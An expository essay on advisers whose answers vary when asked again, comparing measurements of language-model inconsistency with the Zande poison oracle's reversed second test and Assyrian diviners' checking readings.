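# Relying on advisers whose answers change each time they are asked, from oracles to language models

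## Why an adviser's answers vary and what asking again can show

Some sources of advice give different answers to the same question on different occasions. AI chatbots do this, and so did many of the oracles and diviners that people consulted long before computers. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, report a small modern case. A user wanted to know whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection behind the padlock icon in a web browser, means that a site is safe. Claude 4.7, a model made by the company Anthropic, produced two answers in two separate runs. Both began with no. In one of them, HTTPS guaranteed two things: encryption, and a check that the site really holds the web address it displays. In the other, it guaranteed encryption and nothing else. Both answers scored 9 or more out of 10 for quality. Someone who had asked once would have had no reason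 to doubt either answer. Someone who had asked twice would have known that one of them was wrong about HTTPS, but not which one. (The longer list is the better one, since browsers do check a site's certificate.)

Here, an adviser is any source that answers questions, such as a diviner, an oracle, a person or a chatbot. Divination is a procedure for getting answers from signs, such as the fate of a poisoned fowl, the marks on a sheep's liver or the fall of cast stalks. An oracle is such a procedure, or the place or person that delivers its answers. In *Divination*, a survey of the anthropology, Espírito Santo (2019) notes that many scholars treat randomness as the basic condition of the practice. A diviner among the Kalanga of Botswana, for instance, throws four pieces of ivory, each with one marked and one unmarked side. The pieces can land in sixteen ways, so if both sides were equally likely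 to land face up, a second throw would repeat the first only one time in sixteen. The diviner then picks the meanings that fit the client's circumstances, so the advice can vary much less than the throws.

People who consult a chatbot are in much the same position as people who consult a diviner. They cannot inspect the process behind the answer, they often have to act before they can check it against the facts, and they may get a different answer next time. Asking again is the obvious test and usually an easy one, but its value depends on why the answers vary.

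An adviser's second answer can differ from the first because chance plays a part in producing it, the wording or context of the question has changed, new information is available, or the question has several good answers. Only some of these are faults in the adviser.

### How chance enters a chatbot's answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that has learned from earlier text to produce new text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to pick one token at random and adds it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the next token based on the extended text, so one early pick can change everything that follows.

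A setting called temperature controls how much chance the draw involves. If token $i$ has the score $s_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one in 73% of draws at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99% at 0.2. At 0 it skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same question ought to produce the same text every time.

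In practice, a language model set to temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, describes 1,000 runs of the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

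The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from itself before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the machine adds its numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, so one person's answer depends slightly on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though in a separate speed test the improved version took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025)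 adds that the number and type of chips also matter, and that the problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering and so give an early rounding difference more room to grow.

In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the small model gpt-4o-mini produced different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature 0, but different text need not mean a different answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) counted only changes between right and wrong, and found them in 0.2% to 4.9% of repeated runs at that setting. Ordinary users seldom get temperature 0 anyway, because chatbots usually keep some randomness in how they choose words.

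### Wording, new information and questions with several good answers

A model's scores depend on the exact text it is given, so a paraphrase can change them. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured this effect with random sampling turned off. They generated paraphrases of factual questions and mathematics problems, discarded any that failed two automatic checks for identical meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models. Average accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of one set of factual questions correctly in the original wording and 37.4% on average across all the wordings. Results on individual questions varied much more. For some models, the result on the original wording differed from the majority result across wordings on as many as 23% of questions, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. The newest models tested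 were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, so current models may well do better.

Rewording a question also varies the answers more than repeating it does. In a side experiment, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* had four models answer each question in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. When two answers to a question were compared, one was right and the other wrong more often if the wordings differed than if they were the same. Someone who repeats a question word for word will therefore tend to overestimate how consistent the adviser is.

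New information is a good reason for an answer to change, and an adviser that repeats its old answer may be at fault. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped, but a sensible commuting plan should now be different. The paper presents 400 such scenarios, with three questions on each, and the best system in its main comparison handled 55.2% of the questions correctly. The adviser itself can also change. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, warns that systematic drift between model versions looks like noise to anyone who samples at only one moment.

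Answers can also vary because a question has more than one good answer. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, ran one model, DeepSeek, eight times over the same published simulation study with the same list of questions. They scored the similarity of the answers on a scale where 1 means the same content. The one purely factual question scored 0.921, while questions that asked for an explanation, such as why a researcher had made a certain choice, averaged 0.551. The contrast is rough because it rests on a single factual question, and Siebers and Frantz point out that a low score shows a spread of content, not necessarily a disagreement. Still, the difference is in the expected direction, since an event has one right date but many fair accounts of why it happened.

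Variation in an adviser's answers is sometimes useful. Espírito Santo recounts an argument by the anthropologist Omar Khayyam Moore about the Naskapi of Labrador, who chose hunting grounds by divination with an animal's shoulder blade. Hunters who always return to the places where they did well may use up the game there. Moore argued that the oracle helped by scattering the hunters, and that a consistent oracle would have served them worse.

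*The Dice Roll Method* puts several of these causes into one sum, in which the total variation in a model's answers is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{version, time}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interactions}}.$$

Repeating a question in the same words, to the same model, on the same afternoon averages out only the variation from random sampling. To learn how the wording affects the answer, a person has to change it. *Brittlebench* (2026) similarly models right and wrong answers with separate terms for the difficulty of the question, the wording and the run.

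### Consistency is not accuracy

An adviser is consistent if it gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question, and accurate if that answer is right. A bathroom scale whose needle wobbles around the true weight makes random errors, which differ from one weighing to the next, so the average of many weighings comes close to the truth. A scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy makes a systematic error. Its readings are consistent, so repeated weighing will not reveal the error.

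Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions, and its errors are independent, so a mistake on one asking makes a mistake on the next no more likely. If someone asks it the same question twice, both answers are right with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both are wrong with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The two answers therefore agree 82% of the time, and when they do, they are right in 0.81 / 0.82 of cases, or 98.8%. In the other 18%, one answer is right and one is wrong, but each is equally likely to be the right one, so the person needs to look elsewhere. Majority voting by three advisers relies on the same arithmetic and also requires independent errors.

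Now suppose instead that the adviser is still right 90% of the time, but all its errors come from one false belief, which it applies every time the subject comes up. It always gives the same answer when asked again, so two matching answers are no more likely to be right than one answer alone.

Most real advisers fall somewhere in between. In the middle row of this table, the adviser is always wrong on 5 questions in 100 and wrong at random on the other 95, about once in 19 answers, so it is again right 90% of the time.

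| Where the 10% of errors come from | Two answers match | A matching answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 82% | 98.8% |
| Half false belief, half slips | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| False belief only | 100% | 90% |

Reading down the table, the adviser looks more reliable as its agreement becomes worth less.

A chatbot's repeated answers to the same question can be far from independent. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research articles was true or false, then compared the replies with the published findings. In 2025, using GPT-5 mini, 80% of the answers were right. If each answer had had an independent 80% chance of being right, ChatGPT would have been wrong all ten times on about one hypothesis in ten million. It was wrong all ten times on 13.9% of them, or about a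 hundred hypotheses.

Asked about each hypothesis ten times, ChatGPT gave ten identical answers on 86.8% of the hypotheses and was right all ten times on 72.9%, so its unanimous answers were right 84% of the time. That is not much better than the 80% for a single answer. On the remaining 13.2% its answers were mixed, and there it can have been right only a little more than half the time. "There were several cases where there were five true, five false," Mesut Cicek said in Washington State University's *AI gets a D*. Asking again therefore helped identify unreliable answers, but getting the same answer ten times added little reason to trust it.

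Much of the systematic error came from a bias towards answering "true". On hypotheses that the research had not supported, ChatGPT was right only 16.4% of the time. Cicek and colleagues concede that published findings are an imperfect yardstick, and GPT-5 mini was a small free model, but neither point accounts for an error so heavily in one direction. Social stereotypes can also bias answers. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) tested six models in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* and found that accuracy varied with whether the correct answer fitted a stereotype, though the direction of the bias differed between two sets of questions.

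*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy fell but consistency barely changed. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate microeconomics problems five times each at temperature 0. Some versions of the problems contained a red herring, a passage that looked relevant but had no bearing on the solution. The red herring lowered the average share of correct answers, which was already low, by 12.3 percentage points. A consistency index, which equals 1 when all five answers are the same, was between 0.86 and 0.88 with or without the red herring, so asking again would not have revealed the problem. Models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models gave more varied answers. Repetition may therefore give more warning with a reasoning model, although the red herring reduced accuracy about equally for both types.

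Consistent answers can be wrong on easier material too. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports standard deviations of under 0.6 percentage points in scores across five runs of a set of questions on Scrum, a method for managing projects. But the paper warns that a consistent model can misread restrictive wording the same way each time.

### How often the models of 2026 contradict themselves

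The security study that supplied the HTTPS example also provides one of the clearer recent measurements of this variation. Kim and colleagues took 270 requests for advice from a large collection of real chatbot conversations and put each one to five models ten times, at the models' ordinary settings.

| Model | Prompts answered consistently | Average quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 6.71 |
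| GPT 5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

Llama 4 was the most consistent model but also the worst. Its average quality reached the "good" range on only 47% of the prompts, compared with 98% for GPT 5.5.

The middle column is based on a measure of consistency between ten answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, two AI models each drafted a checklist of what a correct answer should cover, and two researchers reviewed the drafts and merged them into one. AI graders then extracted the sentences in each answer that were relevant to the checklist. For each of the 45 possible pairs of answers, another program estimated whether the extracted sentences from each answer followed logically from those of the other. A prompt counted as consistent if the average over all pairs was above 0.5.

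That threshold is lenient. Suppose, for simplicity, that a pair scores 1 when its answers match and 0 when they clash. If seven answers say yes and three say no, 24 of the 45 pairs match, the average is 0.53, and the prompt passes. GPT 5.5 could therefore have contradicted itself on more than 3% of the prompts, even with a rate of 97.0%. The measure is strict in another way, because an answer can lose points merely for being less specific than the one it is paired with. When asked about file permissions in Linux, Gemini 3.1 gave the same defaults twice but recommended tighter settings for private files in only one answer. Both answers were sound, but a user who saw only the one without that recommendation might have left private files open to others on the machine.

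Consistency also depends heavily on how much freedom the question leaves, and it can differ widely between models that seem interchangeable to a user. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models predicted how a person with a given profile would answer two survey questions, running each profile ten times at the low temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs and 0 is what chance would produce, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other.

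Open-ended requests fare much worse. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave models a fixed set of customer comments and asked repeatedly for the main themes: the top reasons for writing in, the top complaints, the top requests for new features. They measured the change between two runs as

$$1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2},$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of themes in the two lists and $M$ is the number that match in meaning. Two lists of five themes with a single theme in common would score 0.8. Claude Opus 4.8, working through the same 1,000 comments each time, averaged 0.765. So a manager who asked on Monday and again on Tuesday could have come away with two largely different lists of what was bothering customers, each of them plausible.

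The variation arose mostly because the model sorted the comments afresh on every run. When Bagal and colleagues gave it a set of categories with each comment already assigned, the score dropped to 0.104. They state that this measures stability, not correctness. The model would have reproduced a poor set of categories just as faithfully.

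## The Zande poison oracle and its second test

The Azande live in the borderlands of South Sudan, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the 1920s they put their most serious questions to benge, a poison they fed to chickens. If the bird died, the answer was usually yes, and if it lived, no. For important matters they then gave the poison to a second bird, and the verdict stood only if one bird died and the other lived.

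The standard account is *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) by the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who did his fieldwork between 1926 and 1930. *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (Evans-Pritchard, 2005), the Portuguese edition of a shortened version, describes how he kept a supply of the poison, let neighbours consult it and ran his household by its verdicts. He found this as satisfactory a way to manage his affairs as any other he knew. He watched consultations over many months, but relied on what people told him about how the poison was gathered and how it was used at the king's court.

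### How a consultation worked

Benge is a red powder made from a forest creeper, with properties like those of strychnine. Married men controlled it and kept women away from it. They met at the edge of the gardens, usually between eight and nine in the morning, away from eavesdroppers and witches. Azande believed that some people inherit a power to harm others by thought alone, and blamed this witchcraft for almost every death. One man owned the poison, another questioned it, and an operator, often a boy of 12 to 16, handled the birds. The operator and the questioner had to avoid sex for about five days beforehand, and fish, elephant meat and certain vegetables for three or four.

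The operator mixed the powder with water into a paste. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, a photograph from 1927 or 1928, shows a man named Bandutua twirling a brush in the poison, with a leaf filter in his other hand and the fowl trapped under his left foot. He would then have put the brush in the filter and squeezed the liquid into the bird's beak. A small fowl got two doses and a larger one three, or rarely four.

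Meanwhile the questioner talked to the poison inside the bird. He laid out the case as he would before a prince, with names, places and the whole history, and repeatedly told the poison to kill the fowl if the claim was true and spare it if not. If the bird was still alive after the last dose, the operator shook it and put it on the ground. Some fowls died in spasms, while others wandered off to scratch for food.

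Azande did not think of benge as a person. When Evans-Pritchard raised the idea, it sounded absurd in their language, since a person has hands, feet and a head. They also did not think of it as a poison in the European sense. Some old men cleaned and ate the dead fowls, and when he protested, people asked what harm the poison could do to a man if nobody was asking it a question.

### The second test

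To ask whether a man has committed adultery, a questioner might tell the poison to kill the fowl if the man is guilty. In the second test, the questioner reports the first result and asks the poison to confirm it by doing the reverse.

| First fowl | Second fowl | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | Lives | Guilty |
| Lives | Dies | Innocent |
| Dies | Dies | Invalid |
| Lives | Lives | Invalid |

After an invalid result, the men had to ask the oracle again on another occasion. They often used only one test when little was at stake or poison was scarce, but a legal dispute between two people required both tests.

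In one session that Evans-Pritchard recorded, the men wanted to know where someone named Bamina could live safely. They asked whether he would die if he moved into the house he had just built, and then whether he would die if he stayed in his old one. A fowl died each time, which meant yes. They then asked whether he would die if he moved to Ndoruma's settlement, and the fowl lived, which meant no. The men asked the poison to confirm this answer, which required the fowl to die this time, but it lived.

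Nobody concluded that the poison's answers were meaningless. One man suggested that the oracle was tired, like a chief who has been hearing cases for hours. Another thought that it had seen some misfortune short of death and was warning Bamina this way. (The sociologist Harold Garfinkel later found that people made sense of randomly chosen answers in similar ways.) The men took the combined answers as a bad omen and began to discuss who was threatening him. Two earlier questions in the same session, about whether a man should observe mourning taboos, had also produced clashing answers.

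In another session, the two tests agreed. A man named Mekana asked whether the danger to his wife came from his own household or from her grandfather's. If the fowl died, it was the grandfather's. The fowl died. Two other men then had a turn, because Azande thought the oracle needed time to reconsider a matter before confirming it. When Mekana asked again, he swapped the outcomes so that survival meant the grandfather's household, and the second fowl lived. He then asked his father-in-law to have the women there blow water from their mouths, the customary gesture of goodwill.

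### What the second test achieves

Suppose the poison kills 70% of fowls whatever the question. If a dead fowl means guilty, a single test convicts 70% of the accused, whether or not they did anything. With two tests, a guilty verdict requires a death followed by a survival, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An innocent verdict requires a survival followed by a death, which has the same probability. So 42% of pairs give a valid verdict, split evenly between guilty and innocent. In the other 58%, both birds die or both live.

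The same holds for any death rate $p$. The two valid outcomes each have probability $p(1-p)$, so the reversal removes the poison's bias and a valid verdict is equally likely to go either way. The mathematician John von Neumann described this procedure in 1951 as a way to get fair results from a biased coin, in which one tosses the coin twice, counts heads-then-tails as heads and tails-then-heads as tails, and starts again if the two tosses match. But with a death rate of 70%, a valid verdict takes nearly five fowls on average, and few Zande households owned more than a dozen adult birds.

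The trick works only if both birds are equally likely to die. Evans-Pritchard noticed that operators sometimes gave fewer doses in the second test, to save poison. If this cut the second bird's chance of dying from 70% to 50%, the probability of a guilty verdict would be 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and of an innocent verdict 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Guilty verdicts would then make up 70% of the valid ones, the same share as with a single test.

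Deciding by a fair coin would still convict half of the innocent, so the second test is only as good as the information in the poison. But the number of contradictions gives a clue to how much information that is. The adviser in the earlier example, with its independent slips, contradicted itself in 18% of pairs. A random adviser does so at least half the time, and more often if it is biased. Evans-Pritchard reports that when Azande ran both tests on a question, the results clashed almost half the time. In the two sessions he describes in full, 8 of the 16 fowls died, and a poison that killed half of all fowls at random would produce clashes in half of all pairs on average. Sixteen birds are a small sample and his "almost half" is an impression rather than a tally, but it is about what chance would produce.

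Asking the oracle twice in the same form would have been a much weaker check. If the poison killed nearly every fowl, the second test would almost always have confirmed a guilty verdict from the first. ChatGPT's bias towards "true" in the experiment with business hypotheses is a similar fault, and asking the same question ten times could not expose it. Reversing the question can, because an adviser that says yes to everything will then contradict itself.

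### From the rubbing-board to the king's oracle

Poison was expensive, so Azande usually began with something cheaper. The rubbing-board was a miniature wooden table with a lid, which its owner pushed back and forth while asking a question. The answer was yes if the lid stuck and no if it slid smoothly. A sick man who suspected six or seven people of bewitching him could test all the names in ten minutes and take only the name on which the lid stuck to the poison oracle. The next step up was the termite oracle. The person consulting it pushed branches from two different trees into a termite mound in the evening and looked in the morning to see which one the insects had eaten. Women and children mostly used a small pile of three sticks, which either stood or fell overnight. Azande took answers from the lower oracles to the higher ones for confirmation, never the other way round.

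The rubbing-board was also supposed to have a second test, but hardly anyone carried it out. Evans-Pritchard thinks Azande must have known that the second test always confirmed the first. The lid moves under the operator's hand, and he may steer it without quite realizing it. So Azande ranked the rubbing-board, which practically never contradicted itself, below the poison oracle, which did so about half the time, and they said openly that some rubbing-board operators cheated.

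Evans-Pritchard thought cheating was very unlikely with the poison oracle. The operator worked in front of interested men, often had no stake in the question, and sometimes got results he clearly did not want. The contradictions were also evidence against cheating, since anyone who could control the outcome would have avoided them.

An answer from a cheaper oracle could also replace the first poison test, so that a single fowl completed the verdict. In one session, a man named Kisanga, who had been violently ill, had already learned from the rubbing-board that a man named Sueyo had caused the illness by magic. Kisanga told the poison to kill the fowl if this was true. The fowl lived, which cleared Sueyo. But this shortcut loses the protection of a second test with the outcomes reversed. If death confirms the accusation, a poison that kills 70% of fowls confirms 70% of the names put to it.

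The princes' oracles ranked above the others, and the king's ranked highest and could overrule them all. A prince had two or three official operators, whom he expected to be scrupulous about taboos. Zeitlyn, in *Spiders In and Out of Court*, a study of divination in Cameroon that uses the Azande as a comparison, points out that the king's oracle was no different in kind or technique. Its verdicts had no special claim to truth, but they could end a dispute. Without it, Evans-Pritchard says, everyone could have produced verdicts for his own side, with no way to decide between them. He wrote in his English text, as Zeitlyn quotes it, that "the authority of the poison oracle was formerly the authority of the king".

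Below that level, people could choose when to stop asking. A suitor might start paying bridewealth to the woman's father after one good answer and leave the second test for months. Evans-Pritchard observed that Azande liked a favourable first test and put off the second, which might contradict it, for as long as they could.

### How Azande explained contradictions

*Revisiting the Azande* (Lombard, Braak and Hillary, 2024) uses Evans-Pritchard's term "secondary elaborations" to describe the excuses for a failed test. Evans-Pritchard lists eight: the gatherers had picked the wrong variety of creeper, someone had broken a taboo, witchcraft had interfered, the owners of the ground where the creeper grew were angry, the spirits were angry, the poison was too old, a sorcerer had tampered with it by magic, or it had worn out with use.

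The excuse depended on the pattern of results. If a fresh batch killed every fowl, Azande called it foolish, blamed the creeper and put the packet away for some months to cool. If four medium-sized fowls in a row survived, they stopped the session and later threw the poison away, usually blaming a broken taboo. If the poison had killed some birds and spared others, it was clearly working, so they blamed contradictory answers to one question on a witch who had an interest in it. This last excuse protected the oracle most, because the day's other answers still stood.

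Azande sometimes tested a suspect poison with a silly question, for example by telling it to kill the fowl if the questioner was going to pierce the moon with his spears that day. If the fowl died, the poison was corrupt. This is a better check than asking the same question twice, because the right answer is known beforehand. But one pass is weak evidence, because a poison that kills half of all fowls at random will pass half the time.

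Events seldom exposed a wrong answer either. Suppose a healthy young woman has a 2% chance of dying in the first years of marriage. If the oracle says the marriage is safe, the suitor goes ahead, and the verdict comes true 98 times out of 100 even if it was random. If the oracle says she will die, he marries someone else and never finds out whether it was right. And when a prediction did fail, the Zande could say that a witch had stepped in after the consultation.

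Evans-Pritchard also gives 22 reasons why Azande did not notice that their magic was useless. The reasons concern the medicines and rites that people used against witches and thieves or to help their crops, but most apply to the oracle too.

| What kept failure out of sight | Evans-Pritchard's reasons |
|---|---|
| The result was likely anyway | People made magic for things that were due to happen, such as rain in the rainy season. The hoped-for event often did follow. They asked only for better luck than they would have had without it. They combined magic with the practical work that really produced the result. |
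| The claim was hard to refute | Magic mostly opposed witchcraft, which lies beyond experience. Beliefs were too vague for a fact to contradict. People made magic against an unknown culprit and asked the oracle only after a death whether the dead person was its victim. |
| An excuse was ready | Witchcraft, sorcery and taboos explained any failure in advance. Witchcraft, oracles and magic supported one another. Doubt about some medicines and magicians strengthened faith in the rest. Nobody generalised from the failure of one medicine. An experience that contradicted accepted opinion counted as peculiar. |
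| Nobody put the evidence together | Beliefs came into play in different situations and so never collided. Families did not compare their experiences of ritual. Stories of successful magic circulated. A successful hunter gained a name for magic whether or not he used any. |
| Society stood behind it | People grew up with the beliefs already in place. Custom obliged them to perform some rites. Political authority backed vengeance magic. Many medicines came from abroad, and foreigners had a reputation for knowing more about magic. |
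| The means to check were missing | Azande did not know the real causes of things such as disease, and had no clocks to show that a stone placed in a tree does not delay the sunset. They had no habit of experiment, so they did not test their medicines. |

Because families kept silent towards one another, one family might treat a death as murder by a witch and set out to avenge it, while another took the same death as proof that its own vengeance magic had worked. Zeitlyn notes that only the king and the princes knew both versions, and that they did not discuss them.

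### Is the reasoning rational?

Evans-Pritchard argued that Azande reasoned very well within their system of beliefs but could not reason against it, because they had no other terms to think in. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that the system was stable because believers met objections one at a time and answered each from the rest of the system, so doubts never accumulated. He added that scientists treat awkward results in much the same way. Robin Horton agreed in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* (1967) that such beliefs work as theories, but he argued that people who know of no alternative to a theory can go on excusing its failures for ever, while scientists eventually let the failures add up. Peter Winch rejected the comparison with science altogether in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964). He argued that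 Azande do not treat an oracle's answers as hypotheses, and that a European who pushes their ideas to a contradiction has misunderstood what they are doing.

Some of the evidence favours Winch. Azande avoided questions with precise, checkable answers, such as whether a man would kill an antelope tomorrow. They mostly wanted to know whether witchcraft threatened them so that they could act against it, and a warning was useful even if the misfortune never came. The oracle also settled disputes, which a fair coin toss can do if everyone accepts the result.

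Azande took so much trouble over the oracle's answers that they must have cared whether they were true. They tested new poison, threw out poison that no longer worked, checked the oracle with silly questions and rejected contradictory verdicts. They also thought that a false verdict could kill. A man who rigged the oracle to get the wife he wanted would expect her to die soon after the wedding.

That also counts against the suspicion that the excuses were mere evasion. People did take advantage of the oracles when they could. A husband who did not want his wife to visit her parents could say that the oracles had advised against it, and no one readily accepted a verdict that seriously hurt his interests. But they doubted the particular packet of poison and went on believing in the oracle.

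Polanyi's comparison with science fits the record best, because a chemist who gets different readings from the same sample also suspects the reagent before the theory.

Azande did not count how often the two tests clashed. Each excuse was reasonable for a single clash, but about fifty clashes in a hundred paired tests would have been much harder to explain away. Horton's contrast captures this, but his explanation for it is weaker, since Azande did know of an alternative, the colonial courts. They thought the courts were worse because they could act on a woman's accusation and did not let the accused man appeal to the poison oracle.

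French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, reviews a related dispute about logic. Azande held that witchcraft comes from a substance in the body, which sons inherit from fathers and daughters from mothers. Clans follow the male line, so if one man is proven a witch, every man in his clan should be one too. "Azande see the sense of this argument but they do not accept its conclusions," Evans-Pritchard wrote. The philosopher David Cooper proposed that they used a logic with three values: true, false and indeterminate. Merrilee Salmon replied that ordinary logic was enough, because Azande rejected the conclusion and so gave up a premise, saying that the substance can lie "cool" and inactive, or that only close kin inherit it. Richard Jennings objected that individuals had said these things, but they were not established Zande doctrine. French treats the beliefs as partially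 true, like many scientific theories.

The second test bears on this quarrel, although it concerns a different belief. Its sole purpose is to check whether the oracle contradicts itself, and Azande threw out the verdict whenever it did. So they recognized contradictions and treated them as faults, whatever they thought of the argument about clans.

### What survives in Zandeland

King Gbudwe, whose oracle had been the final authority in the region where Evans-Pritchard mostly worked, died in 1905 as British forces took control. Lombard and colleagues describe the 2022 coronation of his great-grandson, the first Zande king since then. Between the two reigns, the Zande lived through colonial resettlement, several civil wars and the spread of Christianity.

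In *Witchcraft, disputes, and trials among the Azande (2014–2016)*, Braak (2024) found that the inherited witchcraft at the centre of Evans-Pritchard's book had disappeared among the Azande of South Sudan, and nobody he interviewed alleged it. People now fear harmful medicines instead, and the specialists who supply these medicines also offer to identify who sent them. Oracles remain in use. Braak never saw one, but his research assistants heard of people consulting termites in Yambio and two other places.

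An accused man once asked for a test by the poison oracle to clear his name. In the local courts that Braak studied, he swears on the Bible instead, an oath that has no second test. One man went to court after his brother-in-law, on the word of a witchdoctor, accused him of bewitching his wife and threatened to kill him and his family. The court let him swear that he was innocent, but this did little to help his marriage.

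## Assyrian and Chinese rules for consulting several diviners

A Zande husband had one packet of poison and a few birds, so he checked his oracle by asking it again. In the seventh century BC, the kings of Assyria, who ruled much of the Middle East from what is now northern Iraq, kept a large staff of diviners, so they could also compare one diviner's answer with another's. Rulers in ancient China compared diviners' answers too, and Chinese writers wrote rules for how many diviners to consult, what to do when they disagreed and when to stop asking.

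### How Assyrian diviners read a liver

The court questioned the gods mainly through extispicy, the reading of a slaughtered sheep's entrails, especially its liver. According to *Divination culture and the handling of the future*, diviners also used it to refine conclusions they had drawn from the stars. They learned the signs from long lists in the form "if the liver looks like this, then that will happen". Hallo's *Before Tea Leaves* (2005) reports that most of the predictions concern the king, his wars and the harvest, though a few concern everyday events, such as a snake biting a man.

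The Assyriologist Stefan Maul describes the liver as a network of positive and negative sections. Students learned this from a clay model, made in the seventeenth century BC, that had the meaning of a hole in the surface written in each section. In general the right side stood for the person asking and the left side for the enemy, so a bad mark on the left could be good news.

By the time of the Assyrian empire, diviners had reduced the colourful predictions to favourable or unfavourable signs. Wilhelmi (2015), in *Materiality and Reality of the Communication of Divine Will*, describes how the diviner added up these signs to get a yes or a no. One surviving report lists everything the diviner saw, repeats the bad signs and gives the total as five bad and none good, so the result was unfavourable. However, certain "joker" signs could reverse the result or void the question.

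The Assyrian queries were precise. In one translated in *Who Will Appear Before the City?*, King Esarhaddon, who reigned from 681 to 669 BC, asked whether Bartatua, king of the Scythians, would keep his treaty if Esarhaddon gave him a royal daughter in marriage. In another, edited by Starr (1990) in *Will Sin-tabni-uṣur Side with Šamaš-šumu-ukin?*, a diviner asked whether a named man would turn against King Assurbanipal and join the king's brother. Many queries also set a time limit, such as the next hundred days. Events could clearly settle such questions, which the Azande avoided asking.

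Assyrian diviners also tried to make possible excuses for failure irrelevant before the oracle answered, whereas the Azande blamed broken taboos after an oracle had failed. In the Bartatua query, the diviner asks the sun god Shamash to disregard any fault in the wording and any unclean person who had come near the place.

### The checking extispicy

Diviners often repeated the reading on a second sheep. Reports from eighteenth-century Babylonia, and letters from the city of Mari on the Euphrates, call this a *piqittu*, or check. Some of the Assyrian queries also record a "first extispicy" and a "second extispicy". These documents show that diviners made checks, but give less evidence of when they had to. A question voided by a joker sign would have needed another sheep, and a king could ask for a check whenever a matter was serious enough. Sheep were expensive, and according to Wilhelmi,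 cost was the only limit on how often a king could ask.

Nabonidus, the last king of Babylon, described a series of readings in an inscription of the sixth century BC. He asked whether the moon god wanted a new high priestess, and the answer was yes. He repeated the reading as a check, and the second result was even better. He then asked whether she should be a woman from his wider family, and the answer was no. Finally he asked about his own daughter, and the answer was yes. Only the second reading repeated an earlier question.

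The effect of a check depends on when the king orders it. If livers are favourable half the time at random, a king who requires two good readings before he acts will approve one plan in four. If he orders a second reading only when he dislikes the first, he is close to asking until he gets a good omen. The diviners also seem to have asked the question in the same form with the second sheep as with the first. So unlike the reversed Zande test, the check could not expose a diviner who tended to find favourable signs whatever the question.

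### Diviners who could not confer

The king's experts had reasons to slant their answers. They depended on him for their living, and Wilhelmi mentions one who ended up making bricks instead of practising his profession. Scholars stationed far from the capital often had sons living at court, in effect as hostages. One diviner admitted in a letter that he had falsified a result under duress. The kings knew that experts might do this, and gave the same task to more than one of them. The experts did disagree, at least about the sky. Two of them quarrelled in the palace, and the astrologer Balasî told the king that a rival interpretation was a lie. But Wilhelmi thinks scholars in the same area may sometimes have compared reports before sending them, to avoid a scandal, in which case the king would have received the same opinion in several letters.

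The remedy is to keep the experts apart, as King Sennacherib, Esarhaddon's father, does in a text written in his name. Sennacherib's father, Sargon II, had died in battle in 705 BC, and nobody had recovered his body for burial. Sennacherib wanted to know which sin had earned such a death. He divided his palace diviners into groups and asked whether Sargon had honoured the gods of Assyria too far above those of Babylonia and had broken a treaty sworn by the king of the gods. All the groups answered yes.

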